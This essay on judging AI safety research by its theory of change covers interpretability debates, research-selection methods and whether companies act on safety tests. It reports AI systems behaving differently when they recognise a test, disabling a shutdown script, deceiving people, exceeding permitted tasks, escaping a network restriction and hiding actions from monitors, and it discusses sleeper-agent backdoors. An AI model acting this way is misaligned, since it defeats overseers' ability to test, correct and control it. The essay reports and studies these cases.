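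## What happens when real safety work is put to the test?

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose a form called the X-Risk Sheet ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), on which researchers describe how their own papers might prevent a catastrophe. The fourth question asks for a future scenario in which the line of research "could prevent the sudden, large-scale loss of life". Researchers who can't think of one may instead describe a scenario in which the research would be highly beneficial. The form therefore prompts researchers to think about their work's effects but doesn't screen out papers, and Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer settles whether a paper reduces existential risk.

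### A form with fifteen questions

The form has seven open-ended questions and eight checkboxes. Hendrycks and Mazeika include completed forms for five published papers. One is about adversarial training, which makes an image classifier harder to fool by training it on pictures designed to fool it. The table shortens the questions and answers for that paper.

| Question | Answer for adversarial training |
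|---|---|
| 1. How should the work reduce existential risk? | A powerful AI will exploit any flaw in the objective it is given, so objectives need to withstand attack |
| 2. Which dangers does it reduce directly? | An AI gaming its objective, or aggressively carrying out the wrong routine |
| 3. Which factors does it improve indirectly? | Layered defenses, the cost of safety features, monitoring tools, safety culture |
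| 4. In what future could it prevent large-scale loss of life? | An AI with power over human lives scores well on its objective without doing what people want |
| 5. Are the findings fragile? | No |
| 6. Is it implausible that a practical system could ever do this much better than humans? | Yes |
| 7. Does it depend strongly on human reliability or expert supervision? | No |
| 8. Does it trade off strongly against capabilities or profit? | Yes |
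| 9. How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | It makes systems more secure, but less accurate on ordinary inputs and costlier to train |
| 10. How might it speed up capabilities or bring catastrophe closer? | This paper doesn't, but related work has improved language models |
| 11. Does it advance the usual tasks of capabilities research? | No |
| 12. Does it help with general goals such as reasoning or planning? | No |
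| 13. Does general intelligence strongly predict the ability it studies? | No |
| 14. Does it improve safety by improving capabilities? | No |
| 15. Is there anything else to mention? | Most real image classifiers don't use the method, but research may make it cheaper |

The fourth answer is only a baseline story, because it describes how an AI might cause a disaster but not who would have used adversarial training or how the training would have stopped the AI. The eighth and fifteenth answers show a problem, which is that most developers don't want a method that makes their product worse. Hendrycks and Mazeika say a method with this problem may not be viable unless regulations require it. A complete story would need either a regulation or a version of the method that does less harm to the product.

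The tenth question asks for a story in which the research does harm. Another completed form covers a set of text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. The answer given is that the researchers modified a software library to run a language model more efficiently, which also helps people trying to make AI more powerful. They thought the harm was small because other tools already offered similar speedups.

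These examples can't show whether the form changes what people work on, because all five papers were already finished. Hendrycks and Mazeika also chose papers they thought reduced risk, so none of the examples shows a paper doing badly. A better trial would have researchers fill in the form before choosing a project and record which projects they then dropped.

### Nineteen reasons to look inside a model

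Interpretability is a more informative case because researchers argued about its theories of change while the work was going on. In 2022, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher then at Anthropic, compiled 19 that he had heard into *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* ("theory of impact" is another name for a theory of change). For example, developers could check a finished model for deception and release it only if they were confident it was safe. Researchers could also show skeptics a real model that seems aligned but isn't, which might persuade companies to slow down. One entry is the question of whether anyone needs a theory of impact for understanding how AI systems work.

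Nanda had a small discussion group rate each story out of ten. The group rated highest the story that interpretability would speed up other alignment research by showing why a model gives bad answers. The idea that rival developers could trust each other more if they could inspect each other's systems came last, yet a reader who tried the same exercise was most interested in trust and cooperation. Nanda warned against taking the ratings seriously. Still, with 19 stories to choose from and little agreement about which were best, almost anyone in the field could find one to suit their project.

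Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued against most of the list. He had given a talk on the dangers of AI, followed by a presentation on interpretability, and someone in the audience asked what the point of interpretability was. His broadest objection was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He thought that if Google DeepMind announced it had caught a model deceiving people, it would most likely have used ordinary prompts to do so.

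He also asked what the "end story" was, meaning what interpretability researchers would eventually have to achieve to make AI safe. One proposal was to list all of a model's features, the internal patterns that seem to stand for concepts, and look for dangerous ones. Charbel-Raphaël imagined finding a feature that responds to guns. The system might be dangerous or just good at recognizing guns, and you couldn't tell which from the feature alone.

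He later reviewed his own post and rated how confident he was that each objection had been right.

| What interpretability might do | Objection in 2023 | Later confidence in the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Predict future AI systems | It mostly explains things that people discovered in other ways | Over 90% |
| Explain a whole model by reverse engineering | This is hard even for toy models | Over 90% |
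| Show whether a model is safe from a list of its features | A feature isn't dangerous in itself | 70–90% |
| List all of a model's features | There is no practical way to do it | 30–70% |
| Detect deception | The tools are nowhere near good enough | 30–70% |
| Control a model by changing its internal activity | This may be little better than prompting | 30–70% |

In 2023 he had told readers with little time to start with his objections about deception and listing features, because those were among the ones he was most confident in. He became less sure partly because a new technique, the sparse autoencoder, worked better than he expected. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many parts, with only a few active at once, in the hope that each part represents one concept. He also dropped his claim that useful interpretability results would be too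 dangerous to publish. Even a well-informed critic can fail to see how research could succeed shortly before it makes progress.

### What the defenders said

Some defenders rejected this way of judging research. In the comments on Charbel-Raphaël's post, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that big discoveries make things possible that nobody could have described beforehand. He gave the example of electricity, whose uses nobody could have listed before knowing what it was. But he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably working on interpretability.

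Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind offered some stories, including one in which AI systems debate each other and can criticize each other's internal reasoning as well as their arguments. But he said he didn't try too hard to work backwards from these stories to today's projects, because nobody can predict which tools years of research will produce.

Charbel-Raphaël had warned that interpretability could help make AI more powerful, and that training a model against an interpretability tool might teach it to fool the tool. Shah replied that both warnings apply to any technique for building aligned models. If they are reasons to drop interpretability, they are also reasons to drop most other alignment research, so they can't help a researcher choose between them. They could still help someone choose between alignment research and a long pause in AI development, and Shah suspected that Charbel-Raphaël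 really wanted the pause.

Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, agreed with part of the criticism. He thought mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model by working up from its smallest parts, would be useful only if it achieved very ambitious goals. He estimated that explaining a model with a trillion parameters this way would take at least 200,000 pages. He could see more clearly how methods that start from the model's overall behavior might be useful, since they could help without explaining everything.

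*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later reply, points out that a blanket critique has to show that interpretability makes little difference to safety in the vast majority of possible worlds. Defenders can answer with a plausible set of worlds where it helps, and don't have to show that it would probably save humanity. This is a reason not to abandon the whole field, but it isn't enough for a researcher to decide whether to join it.

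### What Google DeepMind dropped

Nanda later led a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Around early December 2025, the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why the team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. Nanda (2025) presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team still considered complete reverse engineering a reasonable bet for some people, but it was disappointed with the progress so far, including its own.

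It had also cut back its research on sparse autoencoders, after spending much of 2024 on them. The team had pursued them because they might make any of a model's internal activity readable to people, which would make many other tasks easier. For months it measured how closely the autoencoders reproduced a model's activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how good they had to be for the autoencoders to be useful.

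The team learned more by trying to use sparse autoencoders. It had predicted that a classifier built on one would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means making a model forget something. They did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a person or place. The team concluded that the technique was useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

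Simpler methods also did well in two other cases. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a pattern of internal activity connected with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The team had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

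In the other case, Nanda's team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When the team stated clearly in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team did not need to examine the model's internals, much as Charbel-Raphaël would have predicted.

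However, the Claude case is evidence against his broadest objection, because looking inside the model helped repair an evaluation that had stopped working. Nanda's list included checking a finished model before release, but not making the model behave as if nobody were testing it. A planner who judged interpretability only by that list would have missed one of its more useful applications.

The team now starts many projects with a theory of change, picks a smaller goal that would help carry it out, and then looks for a task on today's models that would show progress towards that goal. For instance, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, the task might be to stop a current model from doing so.

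*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to this approach because interpretability takes extra work but has to compete with methods that don't look inside the model. It argues that the research that survives is then whatever scores best, even if it adds little understanding. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, is closer to the DeepMind team's view and would judge interpretability by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called working out what models are thinking "a task of overriding importance". The DeepMind team's disappointment is consistent with this, because a problem can be important even if no current method is good enough to solve it. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika gave research on understanding AI systems their highest rating for importance and their lowest for tractability.

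### Do companies hold back when a test finds danger?

Even a perfect test for deception can prevent a catastrophe only if somebody acts on the result. In the comments on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Shah wrote that auditing a finished model "does not have a great story for wins". If the model is safe, the audit changes nothing. If the audit finds that the model would kill everyone, its developer holds it back and someone else builds a similar one. A year later he thought he had undersold audits, because developers might race less if they knew their rivals were carefully checking their own models.

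The OpenBrain evaluator from the earlier example has the same problem, since their story only works if OpenBrain holds back when a test reveals danger. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

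This is good evidence that bad test results can stop a release, but it differs from the evaluator's story in two ways. First, OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, because customers dislike a product that oversteps its instructions and misreports what it did. A company might respond differently to a danger its customers would never notice. Second, OpenAI didn't abandon the model. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model, which could help shape future versions of GPT-6.

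OpenAI had responded differently to a danger in the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI rated that model's cybersecurity abilities as "critical" because, with the right tools, it could find unknown vulnerabilities and attack secure systems without human help. OpenAI still released the model, but Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities, so the rating did affect the release.

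The UK's AI Security Institute also tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated computer networks before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorized attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and then did it anyway. The institute tested it without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation, so the results are weaker evidence of danger than the percentages suggest. Still, the model's release shows that a worrying test doesn't always keep a model off the market.

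The most drastic response followed an accident on September 20, when an OpenAI research model that was supposed to train offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1. The short pause gave OpenAI time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and to fix the flaws they found.

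OpenAI also responded to outside evaluators. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, said that a pilot review earlier in 2026 had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, though they hadn't verified this. Evaluators' work can therefore be useful without stopping a release, if the company fixes what they find.

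Anthropic's written policy moved the other way in February 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. An evaluator there can no longer rely on the pledge, so their explanation of how their work could prevent a catastrophe now depends partly on how close Anthropic's competitors are. Dropping the pledge doesn't show that Anthropic would ignore a bad result.

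It's hard to tell from a few cases how often companies hold back. Suppose three tests find serious danger, and the company decides independently each time. If it holds back 80% of the time, there is a 99% chance that it will do so at least once. If it holds back only 30% of the time, the chance is still 66%. Seeing a company hold back once is therefore only weak evidence that it usually does. The public may also never hear of bad results that a company ignored.

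Timing also matters, because the same test results might not have stopped a release in a calmer year. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after months of incidents, including one in July in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Earlier in September, OpenAI's chief executive had joined calls for slower AI development. The 2026 cases make it more believable that a company will respond to its evaluators, but they provide much less support for the rest of the evaluator's story, in which the response prevents someone from building unsafe superintelligence.

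### Did anyone change course?

Nanda was already an interpretability researcher when he wrote his list, which took him between one and three hours. It mostly gives reasons for work that he and others had already chosen. Looking back, he thought it better to keep several stories in mind than to work backwards from one that is "specific and fragile". The exercise could still expose a gap in someone's reasoning. One reader who recommended the list had long assumed that interpretability must help somehow, but had found it surprisingly hard to say how.

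Criticism didn't necessarily change people's plans either. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, was thinking of doing more interpretability work and read Charbel-Raphaël's post to see whether it would change his mind. It mostly didn't. He thought much of the post showed only that existing work was unimpressive, and he believed people could do better. He still wanted everyone considering the field to read it.

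Charbel-Raphaël did change course. He co-founded the French Center for AI Safety and was very confident that this reduced risk more than his previous work. But he no longer considered interpretability a priority when he wrote his post, so the post may explain a decision he had already made.

The DeepMind team is the clearest example of researchers changing their work, and it did so mostly because of experimental results. The case for sparse autoencoders sounded just as good after the disappointing results as before them, and the team doubted that it could have reached its conclusion with any confidence without trying them on real tasks. Theories of change still helped the team choose which tasks to try. The team now also sets a deadline for exploratory work, ideally about two weeks, and recommends moving on if nobody can then find a task that would show whether the idea is useful.

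## Does working backwards find better research than following promising results?

Experimental results changed the DeepMind team's plans more than arguments did, and some researchers use results to choose their projects from the start. In *How I select alignment research projects*, a 2024 interview, Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, describes two ways he chooses projects. Sometimes he picks a problem and looks for an approach that would make progress on it (backchaining, which he calls "top-down"). At other times he notices that a technique seems to work and pursues it with only a rough idea of why it matters (forward-chaining, which he calls "bottom-up"). He couldn't say which he used more.

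### Starting from a result

One of Perez's bottom-up projects was about situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of whether someone is training or testing it. This knowledge later spoiled Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Perez woke up wondering how a model would answer a question, tried it, and got an interesting result. He hadn't first ranked the problem against others or spent half a day reading about it. With projects like this, he writes up about a day's experiments and a guess at why they matter, then uses colleagues' comments to decide whether to go on. If the idea turns out unimportant, he may have lost only a few hours.

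Another project changed direction halfway through. As an intern at DeepMind, Perez wanted a set of questions that people couldn't answer, so he could test ways of supervising AI systems on them. He searched real Google queries, but most were dull and factual. A colleague suggested having a language model write the questions, and the ones she sent him were so much better that the team switched to generating questions that week. This eventually led to a paper on using one language model to find inputs that make another misbehave, which Perez could hardly have planned by working backwards from his original goal.

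The sleeper agents project needed more planning. Its researchers gave models hidden bad behavior and tested whether standard safety training would remove it, which in some cases it didn't. Before that, Perez's colleague Evan Hubinger spent about a week thinking about which kind of failure the team should demonstrate. Quick experiments couldn't have shown which failure would be scientifically interesting or would persuade policymakers.

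Many projects combine the two approaches. Perez's team chose to work on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand attempts to make it misbehave, because the problem was becoming urgent. But the team used experiments to choose among training the model to resist attacks, monitoring it during use, and looking at its internal activity.

### Would someone else have done it anyway?

One commenter wrote that others should not copy how Perez chooses projects. In the commenter's view, he works forward from whatever seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. The commenter expected this to produce publications that people discuss but that make almost no difference, because someone else would probably have done something similar.

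This is the objection Bailey faced about the company job, applied to ideas. It is plausible, since many others could run an experiment that takes one researcher an afternoon. However, the commenter argued from what one would expect in advance and didn't show that other teams had been about to produce Perez's results. Perez says in the interview that when he checks what another group is doing, it is almost always working on a somewhat different problem or from a different angle. That is some evidence against the objection, though a different angle doesn't guarantee an important difference. If the group really is doing the same thing, he suggests joining it or moving on.

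Perez replied that some promising research agendas get too little work, and that a person who works quickly and well could double the amount of good work on one of them. He added that his approach is wrong for anyone who thinks the existing agendas are unpromising or already get more work than they deserve. He suspected the disagreement was partly about whether alignment research is short of ideas or of people to carry them out.

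As with the safeguard for Magma's system, work that someone else would eventually do can still matter if it is done sooner. Suppose an agenda needs 40 years of one person's work and ten people are working on it, so they will finish in four years. If the work divides evenly, an eleventh person would bring that forward by about four months, and doubling the team would bring it forward by two years. But if the agenda can't make AI safe, finishing it early wouldn't prevent a catastrophe, and a better idea would help far more than ten extra people.

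### Ideas or execution?

Perez recommends Dettmers's *Credit Assignment Deep Learning* (2017) to explain when each kind of work has more effect. Dettmers argues that ideas, communication and implementation deserve equal credit for the impact of research, because none of them achieves anything without the others. If one person has all the ideas, a thousand people communicate them and another thousand implement them, the person with the ideas gets a third of the credit and everyone else gets a three-thousandth each. If ideas are plentiful and only one person can make them work, that person gets a third of the credit. A researcher who follows this reasoning should do whichever kind of work the fewest people are doing.

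Credit for work doesn't measure how much difference one person made, though. A reader of the post suggested using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each person the average amount they add when a group assembles in random order. Dettmers expected the results to be quite similar. But suppose one person has an idea and any one of a thousand programmers could implement it. The Shapley value gives the person with the idea 1,000/1,001 of the credit, because they complete a working team unless they arrive first. This is much closer to the commenter's complaint about Perez, since a programmer whom 999 others could replace makes almost no difference.

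Nobody has measured which kind of work AI safety lacks. Perez thinks people often discuss an area for a long time without turning it into an experiment. In *Ideas not mattering is a psyop*, Malina, Guzey and Aschenbrenner say that their scientist friends are desperate for research ideas, and that good execution depends on good ideas. These are impressions from different circles, and both could be right. Turning a much-discussed worry into an afternoon's experiment takes both an idea and execution.

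What is in short supply can also change quickly. Perez needed test questions that would show whether models say they want power. He wrote some by hand and paid a contractor for more, and each round took about a week. Then he spent a weekend getting language models to write them and had hundreds of tests. Once a model can do this work, knowing what to ask it for becomes more valuable.

*The Field of AI Alignment*, a critical essay on LessWrong, compares much of the field to someone who searches for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Following promising results carries this risk because it favors problems on which progress is easy to see. But a reader of the essay pointed out that working backwards makes it hard to decide whom to fund if good work can look like nonsense to outsiders for years.

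### Could training produce the feared behavior?

Researchers can also work backwards from a feared failure to find out whether it deserves attention. *The "Backchaining to Local Search" Technique in AI Alignment* (adamShimi, 2020) describes a way of doing this that adamShimi learned from Hubinger. AI systems are usually trained by local search, which means improving something through small changes. The researcher names a bad behavior and asks how local search could produce a system that has it, whereas people tend to imagine how a clever villain would cheat.

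Shimi's example is a system that learns to maximize the time its camera sees a friend called Tom smiling. It could cheat by putting a picture of Tom's smiling face in front of the camera. Small changes to this behavior would make the score much worse, so if training produced it, it would probably persist. Using a picture is also easier than making a real person smile all day. Shimi concludes that this sort of cheating should be common, and points to a list of AI systems that have gamed their objectives in similar ways.

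The argument better explains why training would keep the trick than how training would find it. A system that has never put anything in front of its camera may get no reward for nearly doing so. Shimi thinks many starting points would lead to the trick, but that depends on how the system explores. The recorded cases are therefore important, because they show that training does find such tricks.

If a researcher can't find a route from training to the feared behavior, there may be no likely route, or they may have missed one. The question may also be the wrong one, because some problems are about theory rather than a particular behavior. The technique also assumes that developers will build powerful AI with roughly today's training methods. Rohin Shah called himself a big fan of the technique because he learned from it that several concepts he found confusing were themselves muddled.

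### Defining a concept backwards

Shimi was less happy with working backwards in a later project, which tried to define goal-directedness, the property of acting in pursuit of a goal. Working forwards meant starting from philosophers' and ordinary people's intuitions about what it means to have a goal. To work backwards, one instead started from arguments that AI is dangerous and worked out what "goal-directed" would have to mean for those arguments to hold.

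One such argument, by Stephen Omohundro, is that an AI with almost any goal will try to improve itself, because a more capable AI is more likely to achieve its goal. Shimi asked what this requires of the AI and found only that the AI must do things that clearly help it reach its goal, which was the idea the definition was meant to explain. The other arguments Shimi looked at gave the same answer, so Shimi stopped using the backward approach. Shimi planned instead to build a definition from intuitions, test it against those intuitions, and only then test it against the arguments about risk.

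A commenter objected that the two approaches are hardly distinct. Someone who uses only intuitions about human goals will probably miss important ideas, and anyone who uses intuitions about superintelligence is already thinking about the danger the concept is meant to explain. The commenter also doubted that goal-directedness has a single underlying definition, any more than "table" or "democracy" does, and suggested asking instead which mental traits make an AI dangerous, which of those add little to its usefulness, and how training could avoid them. Another reader worried that testing definitions against intuitions would rule out some that work well in the arguments about risk.

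Shimi accepted that the distinction didn't hold up, but still preferred to find a core concept and then adapt it to AI safety. Shimi's backward approach had gone wrong because it stopped after one step, from the danger to "pursues goals", a phrase as unclear as the original. The commenter worked back further, to traits that described kinds of thinking a researcher might look for in a system or try to prevent.

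### A maze where aiming for the exit fails

Experiments in computer science suggest that aiming directly at a goal can make it harder to reach. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot navigating a maze. A program tried out many controllers, selected some, and made slightly altered copies of them. One version of the program favored robots that finished closest to the exit in a straight line. Another, called novelty search, favored robots that finished far from where earlier robots had, whether or not that was near the exit. A third version selected robots at random, as a control.

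Lehman and Stanley ran each version 40 times on two mazes, with up to 250,000 robot trials in each run. The harder maze had dead ends close to the exit, so a robot could look nearly successful while on the wrong side of a wall.

| How the program selected robots | Runs that solved the medium maze | Runs that solved the hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Most novel finishing place | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
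| At random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, choosing robots by their closeness to the exit worked no better than choosing them at random. The right path led away from the exit at first, so the program kept discarding the robots that followed it. Lehman and Stanley argue that ambitious research goals are often like this, because the discoveries that lead to such a goal don't resemble it. The first electronic computers depended on vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes weren't trying to build computers.

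The experiment is weaker evidence about backchaining than it seems. A planner who backchains works out which corridor leads to the exit, then which corridor leads to that one, rather than choosing whatever looks most like the goal. This would work very well with a map of the maze. None of the three programs had a map or planned a route, so the experiment illustrates what can happen to people who measure their progress badly, as DeepMind's team may have done with sparse autoencoders.

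Novelty search also doesn't closely resemble what Perez does, because he follows results that look promising, while novelty search would keep a useless result as long as it was new. His method could get stuck too, if the most promising results all led to the same dead end.

Several other conditions that favored novelty search are missing from AI safety research. Novelty search needed about 35,000 trials on average to solve the hard maze, which would take 96 years at one experiment a day. Each failed robot had almost no consequences, whereas a safety experiment can fail by teaching people how to make AI more powerful. Success in the maze was also easy to recognize, because the program stopped as soon as a robot reached the exit, whereas someone who found the key to alignment by chance might not know it.

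The maze's walls also helped novelty search, because they limited how many new places a robot could finish. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places by wandering away from the maze, and novelty search almost always failed. Research has no such boundary, so a researcher who cares only about novelty can spend a career on work that is new but unimportant. Even Perez begins with areas that other people already think matter.

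### Looking back from finished inventions

Historical studies disagree about how much innovation comes from research with a practical aim. In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense's Project Hindsight traced about 20 weapons systems back to some 700 key research events. It classed 91% of them as technology and 9% as science, and almost all of the science had a practical aim. TRACES, a later study funded by the National Science Foundation, traced the origins of five innovations, including the video recorder and the contraceptive pill. It found that about 70% of the key events came from research with no practical aim.

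Each result suited the agency that paid for it, but the studies also covered different lengths of time. Hindsight mostly looked back about 20 years, while TRACES looked back 50 or more. TRACES found that most of the research without a mission was finished at least ten years before the innovation. Both results could therefore be right, with research driven by curiosity contributing more in the early decades and research with practical goals contributing more in the last few years. Neither study can show how often either kind of research produces nothing useful, because both started from successes.

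Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat (2017) avoided that problem by starting from grants, following 27 years of them from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 10% led directly to a patent, and about 30% led to articles that a later patent cited. Basic research grants were about as likely as applied ones to produce results cited in a patent. If a stated practical aim made research much more useful, we would expect the applied grants to do better, although patents are only a rough measure of usefulness.

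Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) looked at freedom to change direction. They compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which supports people rather than projects and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists who had NIH grants. The Hughes scientists published about twice as many papers in the most-cited 1%, but they also had more flops. Their funding lasted longer too, so we can't tell how much the freedom contributed. None of these studies covers a field that has to succeed before a particular event, as AI safety may have to.

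### When each direction works better

The case for working backwards is strongest when the goal is close, because a researcher with a year before a system's release can't rely on a discovery that might take thirty years to become useful. Perez thought early language models offered so many easy discoveries that a researcher could get further in a day by trying things than by reasoning from first principles. He became more interested in planning as dangers approached, because some problems had to be solved before companies built much more powerful models.

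Following promising results works better when experiments are fast. Perez considers it a red flag if an experiment takes more than a day to run, and a worse sign if the first experiment takes a month to set up. Suppose each idea has a 5% chance of working. Someone who tests one idea a day for 20 working days has about a 64% chance of at least one success, while someone who can test only one idea in that time has a 5% chance. The second person should think much harder about which idea to test. Perez makes an exception for ideas good enough to justify the wait, and suggests that training models on human feedback may have been one.

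Working backwards also requires knowing enough to say what each step would achieve. Nobody knows much about a new generation of models when it appears, so Perez encourages his collaborators to play with it. In areas that others have explored for years, he expects more reading and planning first. Understanding the goal isn't enough if the steps towards it are unclear. *How (not) to choose a research project* describes a week that Garrett, Chu and Johannes spent choosing a project while training with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. They wanted precise definitions of concepts such as agency, so they looked for a general method of defining intuitive concepts, including roundness and whether a piece of cloth is in a pile. They soon judged this a bad project and started choosing again. Its connection to safety was clear enough, but they had little idea how to find such a method.

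Some of the most important alignment problems may be distant, slow to test and poorly understood. A plan for solving them will be mostly guesswork, and researchers may learn little about them from quick experiments. This strengthens the case for having different people try different ideas.

When experiments are easy to run, a researcher can try an idea before working out its theory of change. After the first experiments, Perez writes about two pages on the problem, the proposed solution and the next experiments, and sends them to people whose judgment he respects. He says the most useful reply at that stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded completely. In his checklist *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects*, the researcher Dane Sherburn similarly begins by asking for a believable story in which the project reduces existential risk. He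 then asks whether any possible result would change the mind of the person doing the research.

Asking other people is especially useful once an experiment has worked, because the researcher then has a result to be excited about, and imagining its success may make them even more confident. Like Bailey, Perez compares a project with the best alternative rather than with doing nothing. He advises new researchers to keep working on one project while talking to people about others, and to spend a week testing another if it starts to look better. He warns them against relying on bottom-up work alone unless a mentor can tell them whether their general direction makes sense. But he has seen many of them spend a month reading criticisms of every idea and lose the motivation to try any, when an hour-long experiment would have given them something to work with.

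## Does asking for a decisive difference favour the wrong actions?

In most of the stories so far, one person or team does something that settles whether Magma or OpenBrain causes a catastrophe. Much useful work includes no single decisive act. For example, thousands of people may push for the same law, or a company may become a little more careful every year. One objection to the test is that it undervalues this kind of work. Another is that it draws people towards heroic plans, especially plans to gain power.

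### A thousand letters

Suppose 1,000 people write to a senator in support of a law that would prevent a catastrophe. The senator will back the law if enough people write, but nobody knows how many are enough, and every number from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely. If all 1,000 write, the senator is certain to back it. If one of them stays silent, the chance falls to 99.9%, because the senator might have needed every letter. Each writer therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the difference. A letter adds just as much to the chance of success in a smaller campaign. If 400 people write, that chance is 40%, and one more letter raises it to 40.1%.

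Yet the writer of any one letter would struggle to explain how her letter made the difference. She can say that it did if the senator needed exactly as many letters as arrived, but she can't say why 999 letters would have failed when one more succeeded. If all 1,000 writers give up because they lack an explanation, the chance of success falls from 100% to zero.

The value of a letter depends on what people know about how many letters are needed. The table assumes that 1,000 people write and that every number in the range is equally likely.

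| Letters the senator needs | Chance that any one letter decides |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 951 to 1,050 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 to 500 | None, because the campaign has more than enough |
| 5,001 to 6,000 | None, because the campaign is far too small |

### What one vote can decide

A 1 in 1,000 chance may be worth acting on even if it seems too small. Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that it is a mistake to ignore tiny chances when the stakes are very high or when people run the same risk many times. Suppose each component of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. With many components and many reactors, engineers who ignored such chances would cause a catastrophe fairly soon.

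Parfit applies this to voting. He cites an estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested American state has about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and he counts 200 million Americans affected by the result. For someone who cares about everyone equally, voting is therefore worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit the average American more than half as much as voting burdens the voter.

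Later estimates are mostly higher. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) used state forecasts to estimate that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 election, and that the chance was about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote mattered most. Gelman (2016) gave figures as high as 1 in a million for some states in the 2016 election, but told voters in places like Maryland and Wyoming to forget about deciding the result.

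*Casting the Decisive Vote* (Ord, 2023) shows that the chance of one vote deciding an election can't be far below one divided by the number of voters unless the result is almost certain in advance. Ord assumes that the forecast of a candidate's vote share has a single peak. The peak is on the favorite's side, so the underdog's winning totals become less likely the further they are past a tie. A tie is therefore at least as likely as any one of those totals. With a million voters, there are about 500,000 of them. If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, each total has an average chance of 1 in 5 million, so a tie has at least that chance.

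Commenters on *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), a blog post about Ord's result, discussed when the result stops being useful. One imagined learning that foreign agents had already fixed the count, so that no vote could matter. Another recalled Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, where nobody could identify the deciding vote even though the race was very close. Al Franken went from 215 votes behind to 312 ahead during months of recounts and court hearings.

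These examples suggest that the letter writer would do better to ask whether the senator's decision is still open than whether she can picture her own letter tipping the balance. She won't get a precise probability, though. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) could estimate the chance of a decisive vote because forecasters have data from many elections, and AI safety has no comparable data.

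### Contributions nobody can notice

Unlike a letter, which either changes the outcome or does nothing, some contributions always have an effect, but one too small for anyone to notice. Parfit imagines a thousand people who each have a pint of water, and a thousand wounded, thirsty men in the desert. The people pour their water into a cart, and the men share it equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Once the men have had a little to drink, none of them can notice such a small addition. If such benefits didn't count, nobody would have a reason to add the later pints, even though all the pints together would greatly relieve the men's thirst.

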